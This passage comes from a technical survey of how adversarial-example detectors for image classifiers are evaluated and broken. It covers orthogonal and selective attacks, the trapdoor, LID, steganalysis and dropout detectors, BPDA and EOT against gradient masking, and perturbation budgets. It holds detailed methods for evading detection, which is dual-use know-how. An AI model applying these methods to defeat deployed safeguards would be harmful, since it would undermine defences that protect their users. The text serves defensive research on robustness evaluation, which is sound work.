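Suppose an input has two values, with ∇L = (1, 2) and ∇g = (−1, 0). A small step of size α against ∇L lowers the classifier's loss by 5α but raises the detector's score by α. The dot product ∇L · ∇g is −1 and ‖∇g‖² is 1, so the part of ∇L orthogonal to ∇g is (1, 2) + (−1, 0) = (0, 2). A step against that direction lowers the classifier's loss by 4α, a fifth less than before, and leaves the detector's score unchanged.

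Bryniarski and colleagues describe the perpendicular step correctly in their text, but under the usual reading of the projection symbol, their printed formula subtracts a multiple of the wrong gradient. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024), which trains detectors on attacks aimed at them, restates the formula in the same form. Anyone implementing the method should therefore work from the description in the text rather than the formula.

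The orthogonal version cannot solve the one-dimensional example because the two gradients there are −1 and 1, and removing the conflicting part leaves a step of zero. Images have thousands of dimensions, so some useful direction usually remains, but the method can still make little progress when the gradients are almost opposite. This may be why the simpler selective attack sometimes does better.

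### The trapdoor defence

A 2020 re-evaluation of one detector produced an early form of the alternating attack. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, proposed planting weaknesses in a classifier to attract attacks. For each label, they created a faint pattern of five small squares, called a trapdoor, and trained the classifier to give that label to any image containing the pattern. An attack that looks for the easiest way to reach a label should tend to find the trapdoor's effect, so its images should produce activations inside the network similar to those produced by images containing the trapdoor.

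The defender records the average activations for images that contain the trapdoor, which serve as its signature. The detector's score is the cosine similarity between this signature and the activations of a new input:

g(x) = (r(x) · S) / (‖r(x)‖ ‖S‖)

where r(x) holds the activations just before the softmax function and S is the signature. The detector rejects inputs whose score is above the threshold. With a trapdoor for every label, it caught between 94% and 100% of CIFAR-10 images from six standard attacks, at a 5% false positive rate.

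Shan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the trapdoors. In one test, the attacker knew the exact trapdoor patterns, retrained a copy of the classifier to remove their effect, and made adversarial images on that copy. At most 6.7% of these images fooled the real classifier. When the attacker instead used the original network, from before the trapdoors were added, the rate was at most 3%. Both attackers knew a great deal but made their images on a different network and relied on the images transferring, so the low rates mainly show that the networks had become different. They do not show whether the protected network had adversarial examples away from its trapdoors.

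The designers had also tried attacking the classifier and the detector directly. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020) reports that they used the standard weighted sum and claimed an AUC of 0.76 against their strongest adaptive attacks, even with a budget 6.3 times the ordinary one. Carlini began with the same weighted sum, 100 steps and the ordinary L∞ budget of 8/255, and the AUC fell to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

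Carlini could not explain why the same formula had failed for the designers. One possible reason is the weight λ, which he tuned by hand. He found that 5 was too small and 10 too large, and settled on 8. A researcher who tried only 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 would have missed the usable range. But the two attempts may have differed in other ways, and nobody has isolated the cause.

He then removed the weight. His attack lowered the detector's score as long as the classifier mislabelled the image. If the label became correct again, the attack moved the image back towards a wrong label, in a direction perpendicular to the detector's gradient. This reduced the AUC to 0.02, and the detector caught none of the adversarial images at a 10% false positive rate. The work took two and a half hours from his first look at the code, and he published a recording of every keystroke.

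The designers had also claimed that the detector was secure against an attacker who had the classifier but not the signature. Carlini showed that such an attacker can estimate the signature. The detector catches ordinary adversarial images because they fall into the trapdoors, but this also means that the average of their activations is close to the signature, so the attack can use this average instead.

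Carlini called his break of the trapdoor defence partial because he attacked only the basic version. Before publication, Shan and colleagues changed the detector to compare a random subset of neurons. In their MNIST tests, an attack that used the exact signature succeeded nearly 90% of the time against the basic version. When the detector used only 5% of the neurons, the success rate fell to about 40%. They described these results as preliminary and acknowledged that trapdoors have significant vulnerabilities.

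### Three detectors at a small budget

The following year, Bryniarski and colleagues attacked a version of trapdoors that included the random choice of neurons, along with two other detectors, dense layer analysis and SID. Dense layer analysis, introduced in *DLA* (Sperl, Kao and colleagues, 2019), trains an "alarm" network on the activations of the classifier's fully connected layers. Sperl and colleagues recommended a separate alarm network for each known attack, and their experiments included an attacker with full knowledge of both the classifier and the alarm network. SID also relies on a second network.

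The table gives the share of targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 that fooled the classifier and evaded the detector. The L∞ budget was 0.01, so the attacker could change each colour value by at most about 2.5 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Detector | Earlier figure | Selective, 5% false positives | Orthogonal, 5% false positives | Selective, 50% false positives | Orthogonal, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
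| Trapdoors | 2% | 99.8% | 100% | 50.5% | 93% |
| Dense layer analysis | At most 13% | 83% | 37.4% | 44.1% | 16.3% |
| SID | At most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% | 49.1% | 76.6% |

For all three detectors, the better of the two attacks succeeded at least 83% of the time at a 5% false positive rate. With the larger budget of 8/255, the success rate at the same false positive rate was 100% for each detector. Bryniarski and colleagues also broke a fourth detector, based on techniques for finding hidden messages in images, but first had to find a way to compute its gradients.

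The earlier figures come from different kinds of experiment, so the size of the improvement needs some care.

Bryniarski and colleagues give 2% as the attack success rate originally reported for trapdoors, but do not explain how they derived it. This figure is consistent with the CIFAR-10 results of Shan and colleagues, whose detector missed between 0% and 6% of the images from each standard attack.

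The 13% for dense layer analysis comes from the original result at a 20% false positive rate. (It is listed in the table as the attacker's success rate, but described in a note as a true positive rate.) A lower false positive rate helps the attacker, because the detector then rejects fewer images of every kind, yet Bryniarski and colleagues stress that their attack reached 83% even though the rate was four times lower. Their selective attack still beats the 13% when the false positive rates are equal. It succeeded 44.1% of the time at a 50% false positive rate, where the detector is much stricter than in the original test, so at 20% it must have succeeded at least that often, which is more than three times the earlier figure.

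The 9% for SID comes from running PGD against the classifier alone, so the rise from 9% to 93% shows the difference between an oblivious attack and a good adaptive one. It does not measure how much a better loss improves a poor adaptive attack. Trapdoors provide the clearest evidence of that, because Carlini and the designers each attacked the classifier and detector jointly and got very different results.

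Neither of the new attacks was best in every case. On dense layer analysis, the selective attack succeeded more than twice as often as the orthogonal one, but at a 50% false positive rate the orthogonal attack did much better on trapdoors and SID. A designer who ran only the orthogonal attack on dense layer analysis would have reported that 62.6% of attacks failed, although only 17% failed with a simpler attack. Bryniarski and colleagues warned against applying their method blindly, because future detectors may need a different approach.

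### A loss that pushed on the wrong detectors

Dropping the weight does not by itself make a loss consistent. Yin and colleagues tested asymmetrical adversarial training, published in 2020, with an attack that switched between the classifier and the detector. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that Yin's team seemed to have done everything right, and at first expected the defence to resist their own attacks.

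The defence trains one detector for each class. The "ship" detector, for example, learns to give high scores to clean images of ships and low scores to images of other classes, even after an attacker has altered them. In the integrated version, an ordinary classifier chooses a label, and the system accepts the image if that label's detector gives a high enough score. Unlike in the earlier formulas, a high score here means that the image looks normal.

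If the classifier still gave the right label, Yin and colleagues' attack pushed the image towards a wrong one. Once the label was wrong, the attack maximised

max{hᵢ(x′) : i ≠ y}

where hᵢ is the score from the detector for class i and y is the true class. This is the highest score among all the wrong classes, but the system consults only the detector for the class that the classifier has chosen.

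Suppose the system accepts scores above 0. An attacked picture of a truck gets the label "ship", a score of −2 from the ship detector and a score of 3 from the cat detector. The system rejects the picture because of the ship detector's score. But the attack's loss is 3, and its next steps go toward raising the cat detector's score. Raising it to 5 improves the loss and uses more of the budget, but the system still rejects the picture.

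The generative version has no separate classifier. It labels an image with the class whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the image if that score is too low. The attack used the same maximum over wrong classes from the start. Suppose the image shows a truck, and the truck detector gives 4 and the ship detector 1. If the attack raises both scores by 3, the loss improves from 1 to 4, but the label is still correct because the truck detector now gives 7. Even an unlimited budget would not guarantee success with this loss.

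Tramèr and colleagues fixed the problem by choosing a target class t in advance. For the integrated version, their attack maximised

- the classifier's logit for t minus its largest other logit, until this lead reached a small value κ;
- the score hₜ(x′) from the detector for t after that.

They ran 100 PGD steps with each of the nine wrong CIFAR-10 classes as a fixed target and kept the best result, which made the attack untargeted overall. They had considered using the detector for whichever wrong class the classifier currently preferred, which would have been closer to the real goal. But if the preferred class changed from "ship" to "cat" during the search, the attack would lose its progress against the ship detector.

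At a 5% false positive rate and a perturbation budget of 8/255, an attack reduced the integrated version's robust accuracy from 30% to 11%. A similar attack reduced the generative version's robust accuracy from 55% to 37%, which is lower than ordinary adversarial training achieves.

The new attacks did not bring either figure to zero, and Tramèr and colleagues gave reasons to think that much of the remaining robustness was real. The detectors were ordinary networks with no obvious obstacle to gradients. When Yin and colleagues changed images without limit to maximise a detector's score, recognisable objects of the right class appeared, as they do with other robust networks. Doubling the PGD steps to 200 and adding ten random restarts lowered the accuracy by only one more percentage point. These results do not prove that the robustness is real, and a better loss might still lower the figures,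 but the faulty evaluation had exaggerated the strength of a defence that partly worked.

The detectors for wrong classes were trained to give altered images low scores, but the detector for the true class was never trained to give them high ones. In their re-evaluation, Tramèr and colleagues suggested training all the detectors on altered images as a possible improvement.

### Leaving the attack's confidence at its default

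Sometimes an attack uses an adequate loss but leaves a setting untuned. Xu and colleagues used low-confidence attacks to test feature squeezing, their detector that compares a model's predictions before and after simplifying the image. In 2018, Sharma and Chen bypassed it by raising the attack's confidence setting.

To see why this setting matters so much, suppose that simplifying an image reduces the wrong label's lead in a two-class classifier's logits by 3.

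| Attack confidence | Lead before | Lead after | Probability of wrong label before | Probability after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | −2.9 | 52.5% | 5.2% | 47.3 points |
| High | 10 | 7 | 99.995% | 99.909% | 0.09 points |

Simplifying a low-confidence adversarial image changes its label, so the detector easily flags it. Simplification affects the logits of a high-confidence adversarial image just as much, but the probabilities hardly change. The attacker does not need the detector's gradients or a joint loss, but does need a large enough perturbation budget, because reaching higher confidence usually takes a larger change to the image.

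Shan and colleagues tested feature squeezing alongside trapdoors. On CIFAR-10, at a 5% false positive rate, feature squeezing detected 100% of C&W images but only 69% of PGD images and 33% of FGSM images. Reporting only the C&W result would have been misleading, even though C&W has the strongest reputation. Its strength is finding very small changes, but a stability test can easily undo them.

One detector uses local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which estimates how an input's neighbours are spread out in the network's activations. It caught 90% of C&W images on CIFAR-10 at the attack's default confidence of 0. When the confidence was raised to 50, its detection rate fell below 2% on all four datasets tested.

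Trapdoors passed the same test. Their detection rate stayed between 97% and 100% as the attack's confidence setting rose from 0 to 100, and it reached 100% above a setting of 80, presumably because an attack that pushes harder towards a label is more likely to trigger the trapdoor. Yet Carlini's attack completely defeated the basic version. Varying the confidence is an easy way to expose some weak detectors, but a detector that passes may still fail when the attack's loss includes the detector's score.

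### A patch detector tested with weighted sums

Work from 2025 suggests that the problem persists, although the evidence is less direct. *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) studies adversarial patches, which are patterns that an attacker could print and attach to an object. The attacker can freely change the pixels inside the patch but nothing else in the picture. In the paper's main adaptive test, the patch is meant to stop the YOLOv2 network from finding people in photographs.

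Their detector, SpaNN, looks for regions of strong activation in an early layer of the network. Instead of using one cut-off for what counts as strong, it tries 20 and examines how the pattern of active regions changes. To test it, Byrd Victorica and colleagues trained patches to minimise

(1 − γ) · (loss for hiding people) + γ · (SpaNN's score)

with seven values of γ from 0 to 0.95 and five patches for each value. They then ran the same patches against several older detectors.

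Two of these, Jedi-detect and Themis-detect, caught far fewer patches than the original Jedi and Themis papers had reported in their own adaptive tests. The new patches were designed to attack SpaNN, yet they seemed to beat these two defences more thoroughly than the adaptive attacks in the original papers.

Part of the drop may come from patches that no longer worked. Both methods hide a suspicious region of the picture and raise an alarm if the network's output changes. Covering a patch that no longer hides anyone may not change the output, so the method raises no alarm, but the attack has also failed. Byrd Victorica and colleagues counted ineffective patches when they measured SpaNN's detection rate in this test, and patches became less effective as γ rose. If the same counting applied to the older methods, some of the missed patches were failed attacks. Jedi-detect and Themis-detect are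 also detection-only versions of methods designed mainly to remove patches, so the comparison with the original papers is not exact.

SpaNN itself did better in this experiment. As γ increased, its detection rate fell, but the patches lost their effect on YOLOv2 even faster, and Byrd Victorica and colleagues concluded that SpaNN is robust to adaptive attacks. This pattern is expected from a robust detector, but it also occurs in the one-dimensional example. There, the attack fools the classifier but is detected below a certain weight, and it evades the detector but no longer fools the classifier above that weight. The results never include the range in between, where the attack would succeed. A selective attack, which would lower SpaNN's score only while the patch was hiding a person from YOLOv2, could help distinguish these two explanations.

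## Gradient masking in detectors

Many detectors contain a step, such as rounding or a random choice, that keeps the gradient from showing how a small change to the image affects the score. This is called gradient masking. With a masked gradient, an attack that uses a well-chosen loss may still fail, even though some images within the perturbation budget fool the classifier and pass the detector.

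In an invented example with one input value, a detector rounds the value x down to one decimal place and rejects the input if the result is above 0.3:

g(x) = ⌊10x⌋ / 10

An input of 0.58 scores 0.5, so the detector rejects it. Any input below 0.4 would pass. But the score is flat around 0.58, so its gradient is zero and PGD leaves the input unchanged, however many steps it takes. A researcher who ran only PGD would conclude that the detector cannot be evaded, although trying a few random inputs would evade it.

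### Three types of masking

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from a defence's design, as opposed to masking that a network learns in training. They found three types:

- Shattered gradients do not exist or are wrong. The usual cause is a non-differentiable step such as rounding, but numerical errors can have the same effect. So can a differentiable step, if following its gradient does not lead to the best value of the loss.
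- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next because the defence makes random choices. A gradient from a single run can point in the wrong direction.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, for instance when a defence feeds the output of a network back into it many times. If each of 50 rounds halves the gradient, less than 10⁻¹⁵ of it is left at the end. If each round doubles it, it grows by a factor of more than 10¹⁵.

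Athalye and colleagues looked for these effects in nine defences from ICLR 2018 that were said to be robust against a white-box attacker but had no mathematical guarantee. Seven of them relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, under each paper's own threat model.

| Type of masking | Defence | Dataset | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
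| Shattered | Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Shattered | Input transformations | ImageNet | 0% |
| Shattered | Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic | Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Stochastic | Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0% |
| Vanishing or exploding | PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Vanishing or exploding | Defense-GAN | MNIST | 55% |

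The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, and kept 47% and 15% accuracy on CIFAR-10. These figures can't be used to rank the defences because the datasets and perturbation budgets differ. Local intrinsic dimensionality is the only detector among the nine defences, so the count shows that masking was common in defences generally but is little evidence of how common it was in detectors.

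Masking can also be accidental, as with the coding error Carlini found in Sabre. Researchers often look for it with a list of warning signs, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list does not cover every case.

### Replacing a step on the backward pass

To compute gradients, a program first runs a forward pass, which computes the output from the image, and then a backward pass, which works back from the output to find how each pixel value affects it. Athalye and colleagues' remedy for shattered gradients, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), keeps the forward pass unchanged and replaces the step that causes the problem only on the backward pass.

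Suppose the detector's score is g(x) = h(q(x)), where q is the non-differentiable step and h is everything after it. The attacker chooses a smooth function q̃ that stays close to q, and uses

∇g(x) ≈ J(x)ᵀ ∇h(q(x))

where J(x) is the matrix of slopes of q̃ at x. The gradient of h is taken at q(x), the real output of the real step. If q changes its input only slightly, as mild image compression does, the attacker can simply use q̃(x) = x. J(x) is then the identity matrix, and the formula becomes ∇g(x) ≈ ∇h(q(x)).

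This solves the rounding example. With q̃(x) = x, the slope is 1 instead of 0. With a step size of 0.05, PGD moves the input from 0.58 to 0.53, 0.48, 0.43 and 0.38. The real score at 0.38 is 0.3, and the detector accepts the input.

Thermometer encoding, which turns each colour value into a row of zeros and ones, shows how much the choice of attack can affect measured robustness. Its designers built an attack for these discrete values, which left a classifier without adversarial training at 50% accuracy with an L∞ budget of 0.031. BPDA reduced the accuracy to 1% with about half that budget.

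The gradients from BPDA are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations than usual. It also needs to use the defence's real function on the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth function on both passes, the attack on PixelDefend did not work and the attack on thermometer encoding was many times less effective. Using the smooth function on both passes attacks a different defence, so the resulting images have to transfer to the real one.

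BPDA fails when no smooth function with useful gradients closely approximates the detector's non-differentiable step. Suppose a detector checks only whether each stored pixel value is odd or even. The result alternates as the value rises, so a smooth function either follows every change or averages them out, and in both cases its gradient gives no useful direction. The attacker can still turn an odd value into an even one by adding 1, so BPDA's failure would not show that this detector is robust.

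### Averaging over the defence's randomness

For stochastic gradients, the standard remedy is Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which attacks the average loss over the defence's random choices. If s stands for one set of random choices and L_s(x) for the loss under them, then

∇ E[L_s(x)] = E[∇L_s(x)] ≈ (1/k) · Σ ∇L_s(x), summed over k random draws of s

Suppose that for one pixel value, half of the draws give a slope of 3 and the other half give −1, so the average slope is 1. PGD uses only the sign of the slope, so with one draw per step it moves the pixel value up and down equally often and makes no progress on average. If it averages ten draws per step, it gets the right sign about 95% of the time.

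Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off parts of the network. Its designers tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues took many steps, averaging the gradient over ten random draws at each, and reduced its accuracy to 0% at a perturbation budget of 0.031. Accuracy was still below 10% when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in ten runs out of ten. This stricter criterion is also useful for random detectors, because an image may pass once by chance.

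An attack on a randomised defence should make new random draws at each step, from the distribution that the defence uses. The original evaluation of random resizing and padding averaged over a small, fixed set of patterns, and the classifier kept 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues found that this attack had overfitted to those patterns. The original paper had dismissed an attack over many more patterns as "computationally impossible", but EOT reduced accuracy to 0%.

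The formula also requires a usable gradient for each random draw. If a detector adds random noise to x and then rounds it, the average score rises smoothly with x, but the gradient for every draw is zero. Averaging these gradients gives zero, which is not the gradient of the average score. The attacker can combine BPDA for the rounding with EOT for the noise, as Athalye and colleagues did for two image transformations that were each random and non-differentiable.

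EOT does not fix an inconsistent loss, such as the noise-averaged loss in *The Odds are Odd*. The formula also does not apply directly to a score that is not an average over single draws, such as a variance. This second limitation matters for the dropout detector.

When a long computation makes gradients vanish or explode, the attacker can avoid differentiating through it. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the computation would leave unchanged, and then searches over z.

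### Local intrinsic dimensionality

*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li et al., 2018) measures how the distances from an image to its neighbours are distributed. In a space with m dimensions, doubling a ball's radius multiplies its volume by 2ᵐ, so how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance gives an estimate of m. Natural images should lie in a region with few dimensions. An adversarial change can push an image out of that region in many directions, so Ma and colleagues expected adversarial images to have higher estimates of m than natural ones.

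If rᵢ(x) is the distance from x to its i-th nearest neighbour, measured in the activations of one layer, the estimate from k neighbours is

LID(x) = −( (1/k) · Σ log( rᵢ(x) / rₖ(x) ) )⁻¹

The estimate is high when all the neighbours are about equally far away. For four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, it is 1.7. For distances of 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, it is 12.5.

The detector computes each input's local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) at every layer, relative to 100 clean images, and combines the values with logistic regression. On CIFAR-10 it had an AUC of 98.9% against the C&W attack, compared with 93.8% for Feinman's density and uncertainty scores combined.

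Ma and colleagues also tried to evade the detector. They added a LID term to the C&W loss and searched for its best weight between 0.001 and 1,000,000. When the detector used only the layer before the softmax function, the attack failed on 95.7% of the CIFAR-10 images and all the MNIST images. When the detector used every layer, the attack always failed, but this result is weaker evidence than it looks because the attack still penalised LID at only one layer. Ma and colleagues concluded that including LID in the attack does not make detection harder.

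In the appendix to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner trace the failure to the search for neighbours. They call this search non-differentiable in one place and the LID computation differentiable in another. Both descriptions make sense, because the choice of neighbours changes in jumps while the distances to a fixed set of neighbours change smoothly. The attack therefore gets a gradient, but the gradient is computed with the current neighbours held fixed, so it doesn't account for a better set elsewhere.

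An invented example with one activation value shows how this can trap an attack. Clean trucks have activations of 0 and 3, and clean ships have activations of 8 and 11. The classifier labels an input "ship" if its activation is above 5. The detector computes LID from two neighbours and rejects any input whose LID is above 3.

| Position | Two nearest clean images | LID | Label | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
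| 3.8 | Trucks at 3 and 0 | 1.3 | Truck | Accepts |
| 5.2 | Truck at 3, ship at 8 | 8.3 | Ship | Rejects |
| 5.4 | Truck at 3, ship at 8 | 25 | Ship | Rejects |
| 7.2 | Ships at 8 and 11 | 1.3 | Ship | Accepts |

Suppose the attack has moved a picture of a truck to 5.2, where the label is wrong but the detector rejects the picture. The nearest neighbour is the truck at 3, so following the LID gradient moves the picture back towards it, where the label becomes correct again. A small step the other way makes LID worse. The attack would succeed at 7.2, where both neighbours are ships, but the gradient at 5.2 points away from 7.2. In experiments by Athalye and colleagues, images made with the LID penalty likewise either were not adversarial or were still detected.

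They got around the problem by leaving LID out of the attack. They made high-confidence adversarial examples against the classifier alone, using a version of the attack that minimises L∞ distortion. Within a budget of 0.015, this reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2%. The detector accepted 97% of the adversarial images, compared with 98% of unaltered test images, so it rejected 3% of attacks and 2% of clean images. (The 5% in the summary table is for a budget of 0.031. It may count rejected images as successes for the defence, but Athalye and colleagues do not explain the difference.)

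In the example, an attack that keeps pushing towards "ship" passes 5.4 and reaches 7.2 without using LID. This plausibly explains why high confidence works. An attack that stops at low confidence leaves the image just past the boundary, where its neighbours come from several classes at similar distances. Continuing to high confidence may move the image far enough to have ordinary neighbours from its new class.

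Ma and colleagues used the attacks' default settings and left attack confidence to future work. They also presented LID mainly as a way to study adversarial examples, and told Athalye and colleagues that they did not intend it as a defence. But the failure of Ma and colleagues' adaptive attack made the detector look hard to evade, even though changing one setting of an oblivious attack was enough to evade it. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) also tested different confidence levels in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, and found LID ineffective against adversarial examples made on another network.

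### The steganalysis detector

Steganography hides a message in a picture by making small changes to its pixels, and steganalysis looks for such changes. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) applied steganalysis to adversarial images in *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View*. Hidden messages and adversarial perturbations both disturb the regular relationship between neighbouring pixels.

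Their simplest version uses a set of features called SPAM. It subtracts each pixel from its neighbour in eight directions, keeps whole-number differences from −3 to 3, and records how often one difference follows another. For the left-to-right direction, with pixel values X, the calculation is

Aᵢ,ⱼ = Xᵢ,ⱼ − Xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁

M(x, y, z) = Pr( Aᵢ,ⱼ₊₂ = x, given Aᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ = y and Aᵢ,ⱼ = z )

There are 7³ = 343 combinations of three differences. Averaging the straight directions and the diagonal ones separately gives 686 features. An ensemble of linear classifiers, each using a random subset of the features, then classifies the image as adversarial or not.

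Liu and colleagues wrote that attacks on their detector "cannot be directly performed" because it is not a neural network. They ran no adaptive attack and described how to attack the detector as an open problem. The detector counts whole-number differences, which shatters the gradient and obstructs gradient-based attacks, but this does not show that evasive images are rare or hard to find.

SafetyNet raises the same issue. It converts a network's activations into a discrete code. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) explains that this forces the attacker to solve a discrete optimisation problem. But in Liu and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet, the SafetyNet detector caught only 51.9% of C&W images and accepted only 53.3% of clean ones, even after training on C&W images. An attacker doesn't need to solve the discrete problem if attacking the classifier alone already reduces the detector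 to near guessing.

Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the counting step in SPAM with a differentiable version. Instead of adding 1 for every pair of differences in the right range, their version adds the difference divided by the whole number it rounds down to. A difference of 2.4 falls in the group for 2 and adds 2.4/2 = 1.2, so the count has a slope of 1/2 there instead of 0. The printed formula divides by zero when the difference is 0, and they do not explain how they handled that case. They used the gradients of this version to attack a detector that used the original, non-differentiable features.

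At a 5% false positive rate, the orthogonal attack succeeded on 98.8% of ImageNet images with an L∞ budget of 0.01, and on 100% with a budget of 8/255. The evaluation included no other attacks because the detector could process only one image per second.

At a 50% false positive rate, the success rates were 54% and 62%. Bryniarski and colleagues found it difficult to push an image's score below that of the unaltered original. The attacked images therefore scored about the same as clean ones, so a threshold that rejects half of the clean images also rejects about half of the attacks. This is enough to defeat the detector, whose AUC was almost exactly 0.5.

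Bryniarski and colleagues compare their adaptive attack's 98.8% success rate with an earlier rate of 3%, which they describe as the best that Liu and colleagues' attacks achieved. The original results include higher rates. SPAM missed 2.9% of FGSM images at the largest budget, but 15.2% of DeepFool images and 32.2% of C&W images. It also rejected 30.4% of clean images in the C&W test. The adaptive attack is still far more successful, but part of the apparent rise comes from using a weak attack as the baseline.

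In their re-evaluation, Bryniarski and colleagues also replaced the detector's ensemble of linear classifiers with a small three-layer neural network, arguing that the ensemble was not a fundamental part of the proposal. Their description of SPAM uses pairs of differences, which would give 98 features, while Liu and colleagues used triples. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker with usable gradients can evade a detector based on SPAM-type features, but not how often the same images would evade the original ensemble. Running the finished images through that ensemble would have measured this without requiring its gradients.

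They also did not test the larger feature set, the Spatial Rich Model, which has 34,671 features. They expected it to add only a marginal benefit because it works on the same principle. This roughly holds for FGSM, where both feature sets caught well over 90% of attacks. On C&W images, however, the larger set caught 90.9% and SPAM caught 67.8%. A version that gave more weight to the pixels an attack was likely to change caught 93.4%. These stronger versions may also fail against an adaptive attack, but the 98.8% figure was not measured on them.

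### The dropout detector

If F_s(x) is the list of class probabilities in one run with dropout, the uncertainty score of Feinman and colleagues over n runs is

U(x) = (1/n) · Σ ‖F_s(x)‖₂² − ‖ (1/n) · Σ F_s(x) ‖₂²

The score is the total variance of the probabilities across runs. If two runs give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), the mean of their squared norms is 0.66 and the squared norm of their mean is 0.58, so the score is 0.08. Carlini and Wagner used 30 runs and, on MNIST, a threshold of 0.02. With these settings, the detector caught 75% of C&W images on MNIST when the attack was not designed to evade it.

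For their first adaptive attack, they fused the classifier and detector into one network, as they had done with the detectors of Gong and Metzen. The logit of the extra class was

(1 + U(x) − φ) · max Z(x)

where φ is the threshold and max Z(x) is the largest ordinary logit. This time the construction worked badly, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples.

The formula was correct but badly scaled because U is computed from probabilities rather than logits. As a result, Carlini and Wagner found that no single constant c could balance the terms of the C&W loss. If the detector's designer had stopped testing at this point, they could have truthfully reported that it caught most examples from a white-box attack built specifically for it.

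Drawing one random network at a time would not have helped, because U is always zero for a single run. Carlini and Wagner therefore dropped U from the loss. They drew K networks, each with a fixed set of units switched off, and minimised

ℓ′(x′) = Σ ℓⱼ(x′), summed over the K networks

where ℓⱼ is the ordinary C&W loss for network j. This loss uses logits, which don't have the scaling problem, and it is lowest when every sampled network gives the target label. If K is large enough, networks with other random choices will probably give that label too.

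Runs that agree on the label can still have a high score U. For example, with two classes, two runs that give the target class probabilities of 0.6 and 0.95 have a U of 0.06, three times the threshold. U becomes small once all the runs are confident. If each gives the target class at least 99%, U is below 0.0002. The new loss therefore lowers U indirectly, but the attack still succeeded 98% of the time.

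Averaging over random networks is the same idea as expectation over transformation (EOT), except that EOT draws new networks at each step. A fixed sample can work if it is large enough, but a small one can fail, as the attack on random resizing and padding shows.

The attack required much more distortion than usual. On MNIST, the mean L2 distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.68, close to the level that people notice. On CIFAR-10, it rose to 1.1, about five times the usual figure.

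To explain the increase, Carlini and Wagner likened fooling the classifier whichever units are switched off to fooling a separately trained network the attacker has never seen, which usually requires larger changes to the image. They checked this on MNIST by attacking one network and testing the images on another, trained on different data. The images fooled the second network 90% of the time, and 98% when the distortion was raised by a further 15%, to 4.23. Knowing the network's parameters was therefore only a small advantage when dropout was used.

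They considered this a success for the defence, so they did not count the detector as completely broken. The 60% detection rate under the first attack was an effect of gradient masking and disappeared when the attack used a better loss. The extra distortion remained under the better attack, so it is stronger evidence of real robustness, although another attack might find smaller changes.

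## Perturbation budgets that are too small or too large

A test result for a detector holds only for the perturbation budget used in the test. If the budget is very small, most attacks fail to change the classifier's label, and the system looks robust even if the detector does nothing. If the budget is very large, the attacker can turn the image into one of a different object, so a successful attack is little evidence about the defence, and an attack that still fails was probably weak.

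### Attacks that fail on the classifier

Bryniarski and colleagues ran their attacks on CIFAR-10 detectors at two L∞ budgets, 0.01 and the customary 8/255 (about 0.031). They wanted to stay within the original papers' limits but also to compare the detectors at a standard budget. The table gives the share of targeted attacks that fooled the classifier and evaded the detector.

| Detector | Attack | ε = 0.01, 5% false positives | ε = 8/255, 5% false positives | ε = 0.01, 50% false positives | ε = 8/255, 50% false positives |
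|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense layer analysis | Orthogonal | 37.4% | 100% | 16.3% | 71.8% |
| Dense layer analysis | Selective | 83% | 100% | 44.1% | 86.5% |
| SID | Orthogonal | 93.1% | 100% | 76.6% | 98.4% |
| SID | Selective | 91.1% | 100% | 49.1% | 88.6% |

At a 5% false positive rate, the larger budget raised the orthogonal attack's success from 37% to 100% on dense layer analysis and from 93% to 100% on SID. The selective attack reached 83% on dense layer analysis with the smaller budget, so the budget only partly explains the orthogonal attack's 37%. A poorly chosen attack may fail with a small budget but succeed with a larger one, and readers may mistake the failure for robustness of the detector.

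These rates do not show whether the classifier or the detector stopped the failed attacks. *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, 2018) separates the two cases. Its generative classifier learns how images of each class typically look and chooses the class y with the highest joint probability p(x, y). One of its detectors rejects an image x if the model assigns it a low probability under every class, that is, if −log p(x) exceeds a threshold set to reject 5% of clean training images.

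One experiment used PGD on CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and frogs. With ε = 0.01, one version of the classifier still labelled 98.0% of the images correctly. The detector caught only 3.3% of the images that fooled the classifier, less than its false positive rate. The full system accepted a wrong answer for just 1.9% of the images, almost entirely because the attack had rarely fooled the classifier. With ε = 0.1, the classifier's accuracy fell to 21.7%, the detector caught 7.8% of the successful attacks, and the system accepted a wrong answer for 72% of the images. The detector was nearly useless at both budgets, but reporting only the system's result at 0.01 would have made it look excellent.

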